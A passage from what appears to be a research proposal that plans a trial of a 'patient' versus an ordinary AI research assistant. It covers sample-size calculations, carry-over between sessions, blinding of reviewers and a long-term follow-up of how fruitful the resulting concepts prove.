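Suppose the patient version improves these ratings by 0.3 standard deviations. Individual reviewers' overall scores in the study by Si and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the improvement would be a little under half a point. A random concept from the patient group would be rated higher than a random one from the ordinary group about 58% of the time, which is a modest benefit but worth having.

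If each researcher uses only one version, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. For d = 0.3, n comes to about 175, so the trial needs 350 researchers. That is ten times the number expected at the agent foundations conference.

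A paired design needs far fewer, because each researcher uses both versions on different ideas and serves as their own comparison. A strong researcher will tend to do well with either. If the two scores have a correlation of r, the total number of researchers is

n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

This gives about 70 people in all if r = 0.6 and about 122 if r = 0.3, so a small pilot should measure the correlation first. The correlation may be low, since even two scores for the same idea were almost unrelated in the ideation study.

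If every researcher works on two ideas with each version, and the patient version helps everyone about equally, about 35 people are enough. Each would have to give up four afternoons, and some would drop out. Si and colleagues recruited 66 people, and 43 of them finished, but their task was much longer. At that rate, a trial that needs 70 people would have to recruit about 107.

Finding participants is a bigger problem than paying them. Hiring 70 people for eight hours each would cost $84,000 at $150 an hour, the rate human researchers received in the study of automated alignment research. Payments in the ideation study add up to about $123,000, before computing costs.

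### Carry-over and blinding

People learn from a good assistant, which is a problem for the paired design. A researcher who starts with the patient version, which keeps asking for cases, may list them herself when she switches to the ordinary version. If researchers who start with the patient version keep half of its benefit in their second session, the measured effect is 0.15 for them and 0.3 for the half who start with the ordinary version. The average effect is then 0.225, and the trial needs about 124 people instead of 70.

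Randomizing the order doesn't remove this bias, but it lets researchers look for it. They can compare only the first sessions, which have no carryover. With 35 people in each group, though, that comparison can reliably detect only effects of about 0.67 standard deviations or more. A gap of a few weeks between sessions might reduce fatigue, but people don't forget a useful habit that quickly. A lasting habit is also a benefit, so the trial should measure and report it separately, perhaps by giving everyone a final session without an assistant. That session could also reveal lasting harm, such as the loss of variety of which de Rooij and Biskjaer found tentative signs.

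Researchers will know whether they have an assistant, but they don't have to be told which version it is. Most students in the debugging experiment didn't notice the difference between an agreeable chatbot and a corrective one. Experienced researchers might notice, so the trial should ask them at the end to guess which version they had.

Keeping the reviewers blind is harder. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, reviewers judged 86% of the AI proposals to be AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers. If reviewers dislike writing that sounds like a chatbot, they may mark it down for style. Having researchers write the two pages themselves helps, though they will still repeat some of the assistant's phrases. A third person could restate every concept in the same plain format, but might make a new concept sound like a familiar one.

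### Short tests and a long follow-up

A week of use is a much better test than a first impression, but it can't show whether a concept is fruitful in Carnap's sense. That can take decades to become clear. De Luc was trying to calibrate thermometers decades before Regnault found a better way to compare them. There is also no convenient early sign. *TastyBench* judged whether a project was worth doing by how fast its paper gathered citations, and its developers suspect this proxy is flawed. In a small field, citations may mostly reflect friendships between researchers.

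The assistant will also be obsolete by the time a follow-up ends, so the trial should test a way of behaving that developers can give to later models, such as asking for a case first. It should be repeated on a smaller scale when the models change.

Long follow-up also requires a large sample. Suppose 5% of concepts eventually prove fruitful with the ordinary version and 10% with the patient one. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this doubling, researchers would need about 430 concepts in each group, but the paired trial with 70 people produces only 70.

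Researchers can still use those concepts to check whether the short tests predict later use. With 140 concepts from both versions combined, they have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24 between the ratings after one week and a graded score for later use. If they find one, later trials can rely on the one-week ratings with more confidence. The ratings would still need occasional checks, because developers who know the measure will train for it.

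A feasible programme would begin with the tests that are easiest to run. Developers could run the stranger's idea and planted flaw tests on every new model, using examples that haven't appeared in its training data. The tests of lost meaning and shared framings need people, but a conference of 35 could do both in a day if several conferences pooled their results. Researchers for the paired trial would come from several young fields, since no single field is likely to have 70 available.

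The trial's organizers would keep a record of every concept, including those that researchers abandoned, and review them after one, three and ten years. They would check whether anyone outside the trial uses each concept and whether it has settled a case that wasn't on the original list. They would also check whether anyone else later made an abandoned concept work, which may be the only way to find out how often an assistant talks people out of good ideas.
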